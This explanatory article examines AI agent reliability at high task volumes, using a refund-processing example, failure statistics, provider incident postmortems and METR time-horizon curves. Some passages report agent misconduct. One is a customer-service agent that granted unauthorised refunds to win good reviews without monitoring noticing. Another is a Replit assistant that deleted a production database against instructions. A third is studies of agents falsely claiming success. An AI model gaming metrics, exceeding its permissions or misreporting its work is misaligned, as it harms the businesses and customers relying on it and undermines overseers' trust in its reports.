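# How Reliable AI Agents Must Be to Run Thousands of Tasks a Day

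## What does reliability mean for an agent that works at high volume?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to carry out a task in a series of actions, such as looking up a record, applying a rule and sending a payment. Its reliability is how consistently it completes tasks correctly, over many tasks and under the normal range of working conditions. Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and car making have specified and tested reliability for decades. The study of reliability in AI agents is much newer, and it matters most where companies give agents thousands of tasks a day with nobody watching each one.

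An agent's mistakes can also have greater consequences than a chatbot's. A chatbot answers questions, whereas an agent can act in software systems on its own. McGraw Hill's *The Business Risks of Agentic AI* (2026) treats this difference as the source of both the agent's power and its risk. Fortune recounts a case in which Air Canada's chatbot told customers about a refund policy that did not exist. An agent that made the same error and had access to the payment system could also have paid the refunds.

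### One refund, step by step

Take an online shop that lets an agent handle refund requests. A customer writes that a blender arrived with a cracked jar and asks for the money back. The agent then does roughly the following:

1. reads the message and classifies it as a refund request;
2. finds the customer's account;
3. checks that the writer is the account holder;
4. finds the order that the message refers to;
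5. reads the delivery record for that order;
6. opens the refund policy and finds the rule for damaged goods;
7. decides whether the order qualifies;
8. checks that nobody has refunded it already;
9. calculates the amount, including any discount and delivery charge;
10. issues the refund through the payment system;
11. updates the order record;
12. writes to the customer with the amount and the date to expect it.

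Each line is a *step*, one action or decision inside a task. The *task* is the whole request, a self-contained unit of work whose outcome someone could judge right or wrong. For the blender, the right outcome is that the customer receives the correct amount exactly once. For a request that falls outside the policy, the right outcome is a refusal, so an agent that pays everybody fails those tasks.

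Commercial products follow similar steps. DeepL, a translation company that also sells an agent, describes an agent that finds the customer's subscription, gets the dates and plan from the billing system, checks them against the company's policy documents, cancels the subscription, calculates the refund and drafts a reply. Amazon Web Services announced refund-processing agents for customer-service departments on November 30, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026).

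Suppose the shop receives 5,000 of these requests a day and the agent gets 1% of them wrong. That 1% is the *task failure rate*, the share of tasks that end with a wrong outcome, whether or not anyone notices. It comes to 50 mishandled requests a day, or about 18,000 a year. Someone who gave the same agent ten tasks a week would get a wrong outcome about once every ten weeks and might well call the agent excellent.

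Real deployments reach this volume and far exceed it. Unilever's agents process 95% of orders in 11 pilot markets without human involvement, according to PYMNTS's *Unilever Cuts Order Processing to 90 Seconds With AI Agents* (2026). Company-wide, Unilever receives about 2 million orders a year by email, spreadsheet or photographed form, or some 5,500 a day. Fin, a customer-service company that Salesforce has since bought, said it resolved more than 2 million support incidents a week, according to SiliconANGLE's *Salesforce to acquire customer service automation startup Fin for $3.6B* (2026). Salesforce says on its help site that its own agent has had more than five million customer conversations and resolved over 63% of them.

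Lorica (2026), in *Something keeps showing up in AI agent deployments*, looked at agents in banks, utilities, factories and shops and warned that most published results come from vendors or from the companies themselves. These figures also call for caution because none of them is a task failure rate. An order that no person touched may still be wrong, and a refund that went to the wrong account can be counted as a resolved case.

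### Being able to do a task and doing it every time

An agent is capable if it can do a task at all, and reliable if it does the task correctly every time. Two agents with the same average success rate can differ in reliability.

The shop could choose between two agents, each of which gets about 50 of the 5,000 daily requests wrong. The gift-card agent miscalculates every order paid for partly with a gift card. These orders make up 1% of requests, and it handles everything else perfectly. The erratic agent can handle any kind of request but has a 1% chance of making a mistake on each one. The shop should prefer the gift-card agent, even though the erratic agent is more capable. Once staff spot the pattern, they can stop the failures with one rule that sends all gift-card orders to a person. They can't write such a rule for the erratic agent, because they can't tell from a request whether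 the agent will get it wrong.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the general point: an average success rate cannot distinguish an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks from one that fails at random equally often. Two other measures can. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at the same task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. Let each agent try every request five times, and assume that the erratic agent's attempts are independent of each other. Then:

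| | Average success | Pass@5 | Pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift-card agent | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Erratic agent | 99% | 1 − 0.01⁵, almost exactly 100% | 0.99⁵, about 95% |

Pass@k is a fair measure when someone can pick out the good attempt, as a programmer can by running tests on five versions of a program. A shop's agent gets only one attempt at each customer's refund, and that attempt moves money whether or not it is right, so pass^k is closer to what matters for the shop.

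The erratic agent lacks *consistency*. An agent is consistent if repeated runs of the same task, under the same conditions, end the same way. Rabanser and colleagues, who drew on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car making and process control, count consistency as one of four parts of reliability. *Robustness* is how well performance holds when requests, data formats, tools or conditions vary, so that "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" lead to the same result. *Predictability* is whether the agent's stated confidence is a usable guide to when it will fail. *Safety*, which they deliberately define narrowly, is a limit on how much harm a failure does.

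An agent that never failed would need no separate measure of reliability, because it would be perfectly consistent and there would be no failures to predict. Reliability is harder to treat as just capability when agents sometimes fail, as the two refund agents show. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that reliability had improved only a little while accuracy rose substantially. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, possibly because larger models have more ways to solve a task and so vary more from run to run. The researchers acknowledge that combining the parts of reliability into one score is partly a matter of taste, but the finding about smaller models concerns consistency alone, so it does not depend on how the parts are weighted.

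### Failures that show themselves and failures that do not

Suppose the payment system times out at step 10. The agent reports that it could not issue the refund, the request goes into a queue, and an employee pays the customer that afternoon. This is a *loud failure*, one that an error message, a timeout or the agent's own report reveals at once.

Now suppose the customer has bought two blenders this year, and at step 4 the agent picks the older, cheaper one. Every later step runs without an error. The agent reads that blender's delivery record, applies the correct rule, refunds $40 instead of the $90 owed, and closes the request. This is a *silent failure*, a wrong outcome that the system reports as a success.

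The mix of the two matters as much as the total. If 10 of the day's 50 failures are loud, staff can repair those 10 by evening. The other 40 are scattered among 4,990 requests marked "completed", about one in 125, and finding them means checking requests that show no sign of trouble. Customers will report some of these errors, but mostly the underpayments, since a customer who was overpaid by $50 has no reason to complain. A shop that relies on complaints will therefore tend to underestimate how much its agent overpays.

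Digital Today reports one such case, described by Suja Viswesan, IBM's vice president of software cybersecurity, in which a customer-service agent ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. In a fuller retelling by the agent company TinyFish, one customer received a refund and left a good review, and the agent then granted refunds freely to get more good reviews. Review scores and satisfaction figures rose, and the monitoring system detected no problem. The account is secondhand and omits the company's name and the sums involved, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. The mechanism is still plausible, because the company was measuring customer satisfaction and an undeserved refund satisfies the customer.

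Digital Today also describes a beverage maker whose system failed to recognise new holiday labels and kept ordering more production, which left the company with hundreds of thousands of surplus units. Each order may not have looked alarming on its own. The damage came from repeating the error before anyone noticed, which an agent working at high volume can do very quickly.

### How often, and how bad

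A failure rate counts failures but doesn't measure how serious each one is. Suppose the agent omits a $5 delivery charge from each of 40 refunds in one day. Correcting those 40 failures costs the shop $200. On another day, the agent misplaces a decimal point and refunds $9,000 for a $90 blender, which is one failure and an overpayment of $8,910. The first day has 40 times as many failures, but the amount of money involved in the second day's error is about 45 times as large. Both days would meet a target such as "no more than 1% wrong", so the shop couldn't use that target to decide which day to worry about.

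The usual way to combine frequency and severity is to multiply them. Rabanser and colleagues multiply the share of tasks in which an agent breaks a rule by the average severity of those violations, scored as 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. They leave the result out of their overall reliability score. They argue that an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

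On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service test in which agents issue refunds, change bookings and process cancellations, Rabanser and colleagues found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model they tested, while severe violations were rare. The analysis covered only 26 tasks and used a language model as the judge, so the ranking of violation types is more reliable than the exact rates. In real use, the severe cases that have drawn attention involve agents with wide permissions. For example, an assistant from the coding company Replit deleted a production database despite instructions not to.

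### Many tasks, long tasks, and nobody watching

If the failure rate stays at 1%, the number of failed tasks rises with volume, and so does the work of repairing them. The rate itself rises with the length of a task, because each further step is another chance to go wrong and one bad step can spoil everything after it, as choosing the wrong blender did at step 4. At 12 steps each, the shop's 5,000 requests come to 60,000 steps a day. If a single bad step is enough to ruin a request, an agent that gets only about one step in 1,200 wrong still leaves the shop with 50 failed requests to repair each day.

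A person who works with one agent can catch most of its mistakes by paying ordinary attention. Fortune (2026) describes Rebel Cheese, a small firm whose agent flags discrepancies so that the company can change orders before they ship and avoid surcharges. A manager and an assistant work with the agent directly, know what a sensible answer looks like, and see the output before anything ships. Rabanser and colleagues call this arrangement augmentation, and they credit it with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their imperfect reliability. Under automation, by contrast, the agent's output is the final action. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful for augmentation but unacceptable for automation.

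The shop cannot simply extend the Rebel Cheese arrangement to 5,000 requests a day. DeepL's product can pause before paying and show a person a summary to approve, which would restore the check. But at two minutes per approval, reviewing a day's requests would take 167 hours, or about 21 people who did nothing else. Those people would also know less than a user who watches a single agent, because they would not have written the request or seen the customer's account. To catch the wrong blender, they would have to repeat the agent's search for the order. They would also get little practice at spotting errors, since 99 of every 100 summaries would be correct.

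Checking a sample is cheaper, but it only helps the shop estimate how often the agent fails and doesn't prevent the failures. A reviewer who examines 100 randomly chosen refunds a day will find, on average, one of the day's 50 failures. Over a few weeks, that gives the shop a rough idea of its failure rate. The other 49 customers still have the wrong amount of money, and because the agent paid within seconds, the shop must recover money or repay the customer even for the failure the reviewer found.

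## How do failures add up across thousands of tasks?

The refund agent fails 50 times a day on average, but the count varies from day to day, and it varies far more if one fault can make many refunds fail at once. Silent failures stay in the shop's records until somebody finds them, so wrong refunds can build up to many times the daily count.

### Expected failures and the chance of a clean day

If an agent runs n tasks a day and each has probability p of failing, the expected number of failures is n × p. The number of failures is the sum of the tasks' scores, where a task scores 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Each task's expected score is p, and the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. The result holds even if the tasks tend to fail together.

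Calculating the chance of at least one failure requires the stronger assumption that tasks fail independently, meaning each succeeds with chance 1 − p whatever happens to the others. Then all n succeed with chance (1 − p)ⁿ, and at least one fails with chance 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Each cell below shows the expected number of failures in a day, followed by the chance of at least one.

| Task failure rate | 100 tasks a day | 5,000 tasks a day | 100,000 tasks a day |
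|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5; 99.4% | 250; almost 100% | 5,000; almost 100% |
| 1% | 1; 63% | 50; almost 100% | 1,000; almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 0.1; 9.5% | 5; 99.3% | 100; almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 0.01; 1.0% | 0.5; 39% | 10; 99.995% |

An agent that fails once in 10,000 tasks will fail, on average, once every 100 days for a user with 100 tasks a day, and ten times a day at 100,000 tasks a day. The refund shop would need a failure rate of about one in 7,200, some 70 times lower than its present rate, to have an even chance of a day without a failure. At high volume, the chance of at least one failure is close to 100% for good and bad agents alike, so the expected number of failures is more useful than the chance of having any.

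The second figure in each cell, the chance of at least one failure, also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose the refund agent never makes a mistake of its own, but on one day in 100 a fault in the payment system sends all 5,000 of that day's refunds to the wrong account. The failure rate is still 1% and the expected number of failures is still 50 a day, but the chance of at least one failure on a given day is 1%, compared with almost 100% in the table.

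The expression (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the chance of completing a single task whose n steps must all go right. Separate tasks don't depend on one another in this way, so one wrong refund normally leaves the other 4,999 unaffected. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in which the research organisation METR tracks how long a task AI agents can complete, makes the same distinction. METR would count 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could split up the problems and work in parallel. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. By this standard, the refund agent does 5,000 short tasks a day. If the shop's volume doubled, its failures would double too, but each customer's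 chance of getting the wrong amount would stay the same.

### Errors that nobody has found yet

The daily count leaves out the errors still sitting in the records from earlier days. Once things have settled, their number is

undetected errors = silent failures per day × average days to discovery.

Suppose that 60% of the shop's 50 daily failures are silent and that each takes 60 days to discover. The agent then adds 30 undetected errors a day to the shop's records. The shop finds none of them for the first 60 days, so the total grows to 30 × 60 = 1,800. After that, the shop finds 30 old errors a day while the agent makes 30 new ones, so the number of undetected errors stays at 1,800. This is an application of Little's law from queueing theory, in which the average length of a queue equals the arrival rate times the average wait.

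Both inputs vary a great deal in practice. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs by eight families of models on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service test τ-bench. In 45–48% of the failures on airline and retail tasks, the agent claimed success in its closing message, for instance by announcing a refund that was not in the database. On telecom tasks the share was only 3%. The simulated customer in those tasks can check the result independently, which may discourage false claims, but Advani cautions that 15 such cases in a single domain are not enough to establish the cause. The share on τ²-bench also ranged from 13% to 79% across models. On AppWorld, where coding agents handle everyday apps such as email, payments and shopping, agents claimed success in 76% of the failures where they had filed an explicit report. The shop's 60%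 is therefore a plausible assumption, but a real shop would have to measure its own figure.

The silent share may also rise when conditions are poor. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compared 16 models with and without hazards such as faulty tools and planted instructions. On average, agents falsely claimed success in 27% of runs without hazards and in 61% of runs with several hazards at once. These are shares of all runs, so they cannot be used directly in the formula, but a shop that measures its silent share in a test environment without such hazards will probably underestimate it.

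*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) is a rare record of how long failures go unnoticed in a system in daily use. It documents 22 incidents in a personal-assistant agent over about eight weeks. The failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, even though the system had 4,286 automated tests. About 70% were discovered because a person read the output and thought it looked wrong. The record covers only one system, which Wu owns and runs, and omits any failure that nobody has discovered. If errors went unnoticed for an average of 13 hours instead of 60 days, the top of Wu's range, the refund shop would have about 16 undetected errors instead of 1,800 at the same failure rate.

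An average delay can also hide which errors make up the stock. Suppose 20 of the shop's 30 silent failures a day are underpayments, which customers report after 3 days on average, and 10 are overpayments, which go unnoticed for 174 days until an audit. The average delay is still 60 days and the stock is still 1,800 errors, but 1,740 of them are overpayments, even though overpayments are only a third of the silent failures. Without an audit, the stock would keep growing by ten overpayments a day, or 3,650 a year.

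Even if the shop installed a perfect agent tomorrow, it would still have 1,800 wrong refunds in its records to find. Some of them could cause new failures before the shop finds them. For example, an agent that picked the wrong blender has marked the customer's older one as refunded. If the customer later makes a valid claim for that older blender, even a perfect agent will find a refund on file at step 8 and reject the claim.

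### Why failures arrive in bunches

Fifty clerks who each handle 100 refunds a day make mostly separate mistakes, such as misreading a date or mistyping an amount. But when an agent handles all 5,000, the tasks share the same model, prompts, tools and database, and a fault in any of these can make many tasks fail together. Engineers call such a fault a *common cause*. For example, a new version of the model might read dates differently, a revised prompt might omit the rule about delivery charges, or the order database might return only part of each customer's history.

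The correlation r between the outcomes of two tasks on the same day measures how strongly failures go together. At r = 0, one task's failure is no guide to another's; at r = 1, all tasks succeed or all fail. To see what r does to the daily count, add up the variances. Each task's score has variance p(1 − p). Each pair of tasks contributes a covariance of r × p(1 − p), and there are n(n − 1) pairs if each counts in both orders. If r is the same for every pair, the total is

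variance of daily failures = np(1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

The standard deviation is the square root of the variance and measures how far the count typically strays from its average. For the refund agent, np(1 − p) is 49.5, so if tasks are independent, the standard deviation is about 7 and the agent fails between 36 and 64 times on most days. With r = 0.01, the term in brackets is about 51, which raises the standard deviation to about 50.

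A correlation of 0.01 sounds negligible, and between two tasks it nearly is. If one refund has failed, the chance that another refund on the same day also fails rises from 1% to about 2%. Somebody who compared a few refunds at a time would be unlikely to notice. The effect on the daily count is large because 5,000 tasks form about 12.5 million pairs, each of which adds a little. It also grows with volume:

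| Tasks a day, 1% failure rate | Expected failures | Standard deviation, r = 0 | Standard deviation, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| 5,000 | 50 | 7 | 50 |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 31 | 995 |

When tasks fail independently, a larger operation has steadier results because the spread in daily failures shrinks relative to the average. Even a slight correlation between failures removes that advantage. A pilot with 100 tasks a day would reveal little of this, since a spread of 1.0 failures is hard to tell apart from a spread of 1.4.

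Because a count cannot fall below zero, failures with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 50 cannot be scattered evenly on both sides of the average. One pattern that fits is mostly slightly better-than-average days with an occasional very bad one. If the failure rate is 0.86% on 49 days out of 50 and 8% on the remaining day, the average is still 1% and r is still 0.01. The shop then has about 43 failures on an ordinary day and about 400 on a bad one.

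A team that can fix 64 failures a day would almost always keep up if tasks failed independently. But after a day with 400 failures, even if all of them were loud, the team would start the next morning with over 330 unfixed. It can fix only 21 more than the 43 that arrive on an ordinary day, so it would need about 16 days to catch up. The bad day would also use more than a quarter of a monthly error budget of 1,500, the number of failures the shop has decided to tolerate before it must respond. The formula covers only a single day, but a fault that lasts a week produces seven bad days in a row, each adding to the backlog.

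Some common causes are also much harder to notice than others. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports 2,100 runs in which agents had to work with a faulty tool. Depending on the model, 6–26% of these runs ended with the agent confidently asserting a specific wrong answer. The type of fault mattered more than the model. When a tool returned truncated but plausible data, 38% of runs ended this way. One agent gave total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tested a similar fault, in which a software service returned a well-formed response containing the wrong number. Agents without special protection gave a wrong answer 74% of the time.

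A database that stops responding is therefore an easier problem for the shop than one that returns only half of each customer's orders. In the first case, staff get error messages all morning and a queue of unpaid refunds. In the second, the agent could refund hundreds of wrong items and mark every request as completed.

### When the fault is at the provider

Most companies that run agents rent the model from a provider, so the provider's faults affect their agents too. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) sorted 156 serious incidents in services that run language models into four groups: infrastructure, model configuration, the software that generates the output, and operations. The most instructive cases are those where the model keeps responding but its answers get worse.

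Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes one in detail. On August 5, a routing error began sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on August 29 increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Two more bugs appeared on August 25 and 26. One occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English answers or put obvious syntax errors into code. The other sometimes made the system discard the most probable next word.

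The routing was "sticky", so a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too. For an agent, this could affect most of the steps in a task. Exposure also depended on how customers reached the model, so two companies running identical agents could have had very different failure rates in August. The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

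Anthropic fixed the routing on September 4, 30 days after the error began. Its tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. The three bugs caused different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints looked like random variation.

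A customer would have found the early phase just as hard to spot. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the refund shop would have had about 40 misrouted refunds a day, assuming that each refund stayed on one server. If a quarter of those failed as a result, daily failures would have risen from 50 to about 60. The count ordinarily varies by about 7, so a single day at 60 wouldn't stand out, and only an average over several days would reveal the change. The worst hour would have been easier to spot, because about 33 of its roughly 208 refunds would have gone to the wrong servers and 8 would have failed as a result, on top of the usual 2.

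A similar problem arose in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made its coding agent Claude Code worse at various times between March 4 and April 20. They also affected Anthropic's toolkit for building agents, but not customers who called the model directly through the API. In the first change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, then reversed the decision after users complained. The second was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent gradually lost its record of why it had acted as it did. The third was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100.

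Weeks of internal testing had revealed no harm from the word limits. One evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction. A coding test cannot predict results on refunds, but if the refund agent's success rate fell by three percentage points, from 99% to 96%, the shop would go from 50 failures a day to 200. A change that looks small on a test that agents often fail can multiply the failures of an agent that is usually right.

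Provider outages also make many tasks fail from a common cause, but they are easy to notice. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had trouble within hours of each other, which Walker (2026) called unusual in *Widespread AI outage underway*. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives the companies' separate explanations, including a routing error at OpenAI that lasted about 34 minutes, and notes that nobody had confirmed a shared cause. If a 34-minute outage stopped every refund, it would hold up about 118 of them, more than two days' worth of ordinary failures. But the shop would know about each one and could process them all once service returned.

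Keeping a second provider in reserve helps with such outages, but it may help less with wrong answers. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that the number of providers or model families can overstate how independently models fail. A second provider also doesn't protect the shop from its own faults, such as an outdated refund policy that both models read.

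Failures with a common cause are easier to trace than scattered mistakes. Once somebody has identified the cause, staff can often find the affected tasks with a single search. If Anthropic announces that a model malfunctioned between two dates, the shop can recheck the refunds from that period, starting with the largest. It can narrow the search further only if it has logged the model, provider and prompt version used for each refund.

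## How do errors compound inside one long task?

An agent fails more often on long tasks than on short ones because one wrong step can spoil the steps after it. The size of the gap depends on whether the agent's error rate stays constant as it works and whether it can fix its own mistakes.

### Multiplying the steps

If an agent gets each step right with probability p and any wrong step ruins the task, its chance of getting through n steps is pⁿ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the longest task an agent can finish with a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives

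n = ln s / ln p.

At 99.9% accuracy per step, an agent has a 50% chance of finishing a 693-step task. For it to succeed 99% of the time, the task can have at most 10 steps.

| Accuracy per step | Longest task at 50% success | Longest task at 99% success | Success on a 12-step refund |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 steps | less than 1 step | 28% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 1 step | 89% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 10 steps | 98.8% |
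| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 100 steps | 99.9% |

Whatever an agent's accuracy per step, the task length it can complete 50% of the time is about 69 times the length it can complete 99% of the time. So an agent may complete a task of several hundred steps in a demonstration but be dependable only on tasks of about ten steps.

If the shop also had the refund agent handle exchanges, and each exchange took 24 steps, the agent would fail on 2% of them at its current rate of about one wrong step in 1,200. If each exchange took 120 steps, it would fail on nearly 10%, or 478 of every 5,000.

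Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion from the same formula that a small gain in single-step accuracy can let an agent complete much longer tasks. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.5% doubles the 50% length from 69 steps to 138. An agent whose 50% length doubled every year, starting from one step, would have yearly accuracies of 50%, 71%, 84%, 92% and 96%. Because the accuracy gains shrink each year, anyone who followed only those scores would think progress was slowing.

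The formula assumes that accuracy stays the same throughout the task, that steps fail independently, and that the agent never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues made these assumptions only for the calculation, and their experiments show that accuracy changes during the task.

### Accuracy that falls during a run

The experiments deliberately used a task that didn't require the model to plan or recall facts from training, so any failure had to come from carrying out the steps. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

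All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. At a steady 99% accuracy per turn, a model's chance would not fall to 50% until turn 69. A fall to 50% by turn 15 implies an average accuracy of about 95.5% per turn, well below these models' first-turn accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues also scored each turn separately, counting an update as correct if the model added the right number to its current total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy still fell as the run went on, so carrying a wrong total forward does not explain the decline.

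The researchers thought accuracy might fall because the growing length of the text confuses the model, or because its earlier mistakes make new ones more likely. To separate these causes, they rewrote the model's history to include a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length explains some of the decline. The more errors they inserted, the further accuracy fell. They call this effect *self-conditioning* and suggest that it comes from training, because models learn to predict text that fits what came before, even when what came before is full of mistakes.

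Larger models were no less prone to self-conditioning. "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, were not affected by earlier mistakes. They could also do far more steps in a single turn: GPT-5 managed over 2,100 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3 failed at four when it had to answer without reasoning. Newer models have since replaced all of these, and adding up numbers is very different from handling refunds. Still, a shop that measured its agent's accuracy on the first few steps and raised it to the twelfth power could overestimate how often the agent would finish a twelve-step task.

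If accuracy falls during a run, success should drop faster with length than pⁿ predicts. *Beyond pass@1*, which covers 23,392 runs by ten models, claims that it does, but its averages don't support that. Success averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones in a row, pⁿ would predict 0.763⁴, or about 34%. The observed 50.5% matches the prediction for only two and a half short tasks. METR's results also show success declining more slowly than pⁿ predicts, across a wider range of lengths.

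### An agent with a half-life

Unlike a running total, a software project has no natural number of steps to count. METR instead measures a task by how long a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours.

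In May 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed a simple account of METR's early results. It borrows the *hazard rate* from survival analysis: the chance of failing in the next stretch of a task, given that the agent has not failed so far. If the hazard rate is constant, the agent behaves like a radioactive atom, which is as likely to decay in the next minute as in any other. Its 50% horizon is then its half-life. With T₅₀ for that horizon, the chance of success on a task of length t is

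S(t) = 0.5^(t / T₅₀).

This is pⁿ, where n is the number of minutes instead of the number of steps. Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing one day's work has a 25% chance of finishing two days' work. The chance of finishing an hour's work is the same whether we count it as one task or as six ten-minute tasks.

Ord's account, which assumes a constant hazard rate, fitted METR's data fairly well. The best agent in the data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes. Ord's account therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR had estimated 15 minutes, and the difference is within the margin of error. Ord took this as evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents were poor at recovering from early mistakes.

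People who tried METR's tasks didn't fit the same curve. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. At a constant hazard rate, they would have succeeded on about 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. Ord noted the difference and called for a proper statistical comparison.

### A hazard rate that falls

Hamilton (2026) made that comparison with the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that adds one number, k, for how the hazard rate changes with time:

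S(t) = 0.5^((t / T₅₀)^k).

If k is 1, the hazard rate is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If k is above 1, the hazard rate rises over time, as it does for a car part that wears out. If k is below 1, it falls, so an agent that has survived the beginning of a task is less likely to fail in the next stretch.

Hamilton found k below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for people. Newer models had lower hazard rates throughout, but their k was no closer to the human value.

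Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard rate on February 4, 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because every model's k was significantly below 1. A better fit alone wouldn't have been persuasive, since a curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well. Ord puts the typical k for agents at about 0.6, the lower end of Hamilton's range for leading models.

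METR itself fits a third curve, the log-logistic, in which the odds of success fall as a power of task length:

S / (1 − S) = (T₅₀ / t)^b.

The number b sets how steeply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was about a quarter of the 50% horizon. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1, so b was about 1. A 99% success rate, or odds of 99 to 1, would then require a task about 1/99 as long as the 50% horizon.

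All three curves have to agree at 50%, so the choice of curve hardly matters near there, but it matters a great deal at 99%. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of about 12 hours. The table shows what that horizon would imply under each curve. The last column applies the curves to 5,000 tasks a day that would each take a person six minutes, a plausible time for a clerk to settle a refund.

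| Curve, with a 50% horizon of 12 hours | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Failures a day on 5,000 six-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard rate | 3 h 52 min | 10 min | 29 |
| Weibull, k = 0.9 | 3 h 24 min | 6.5 min | 46 |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1 h 49 min | 37 s | 192 |
| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 3 h | 7 min | 41 |

METR's tasks are mostly software work, so none of these numbers is a forecast for a refund agent, but their spread is useful. The same headline figure is compatible with 29 or 192 failures a day, so a shop choosing a repair team based on that figure would be guessing.

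For a fixed 50% horizon, a falling hazard rate means a higher success rate on very long tasks than a constant rate would, but a lower one on short tasks. If an agent's failures come disproportionately early, more of them fall within the first few minutes, when short tasks are done.

It is unclear from the data which curve is right. Hamilton found that the Weibull fitted better for seven models and the log-logistic for another seven, with the log-logistic slightly better overall. Ord reports that the Weibull's 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the log-logistic's, and leans towards the Weibull because it seems more plausible before considering the data. That is a weak reason to choose between such different estimates, and Ord also calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

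The human figures give another reason for doubt. With a k of 0.37 and a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a person's 99% horizon would be about half a second, which is implausible because just reading the instructions takes longer. Either people fail METR's short tasks for reasons that have little to do with length, or the curve is inaccurate so far from the middle of the data. Both explanations could also apply to agents.

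### Why METR publishes no 99% horizon

METR reports horizons only at 50% and 80% success rates. Measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, because failures would be rare. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and makes it harder to measure how long people take to do them. The result would be more sensitive to the choice of method and to faulty tasks. For example, if one task in a hundred has a broken scoring program, even a perfect agent scores 99%.

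METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, enlarged the task set from 170 tasks to 228. Only 31 of those would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of the 31 and estimated the rest. Changing the task set alone raised GPT-5's 50% horizon from 138 minutes to 214 and cut the figure for one version of GPT-4 by more than half.

As agents improved, fewer tasks were left that they could not do. Cotra, who works at METR, gives the 12-hour estimate a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes how correcting a statistical mistake lowered recent models' inflated 50% horizons, in some cases by 20%. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it also noted that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

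In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgment. In one of these, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

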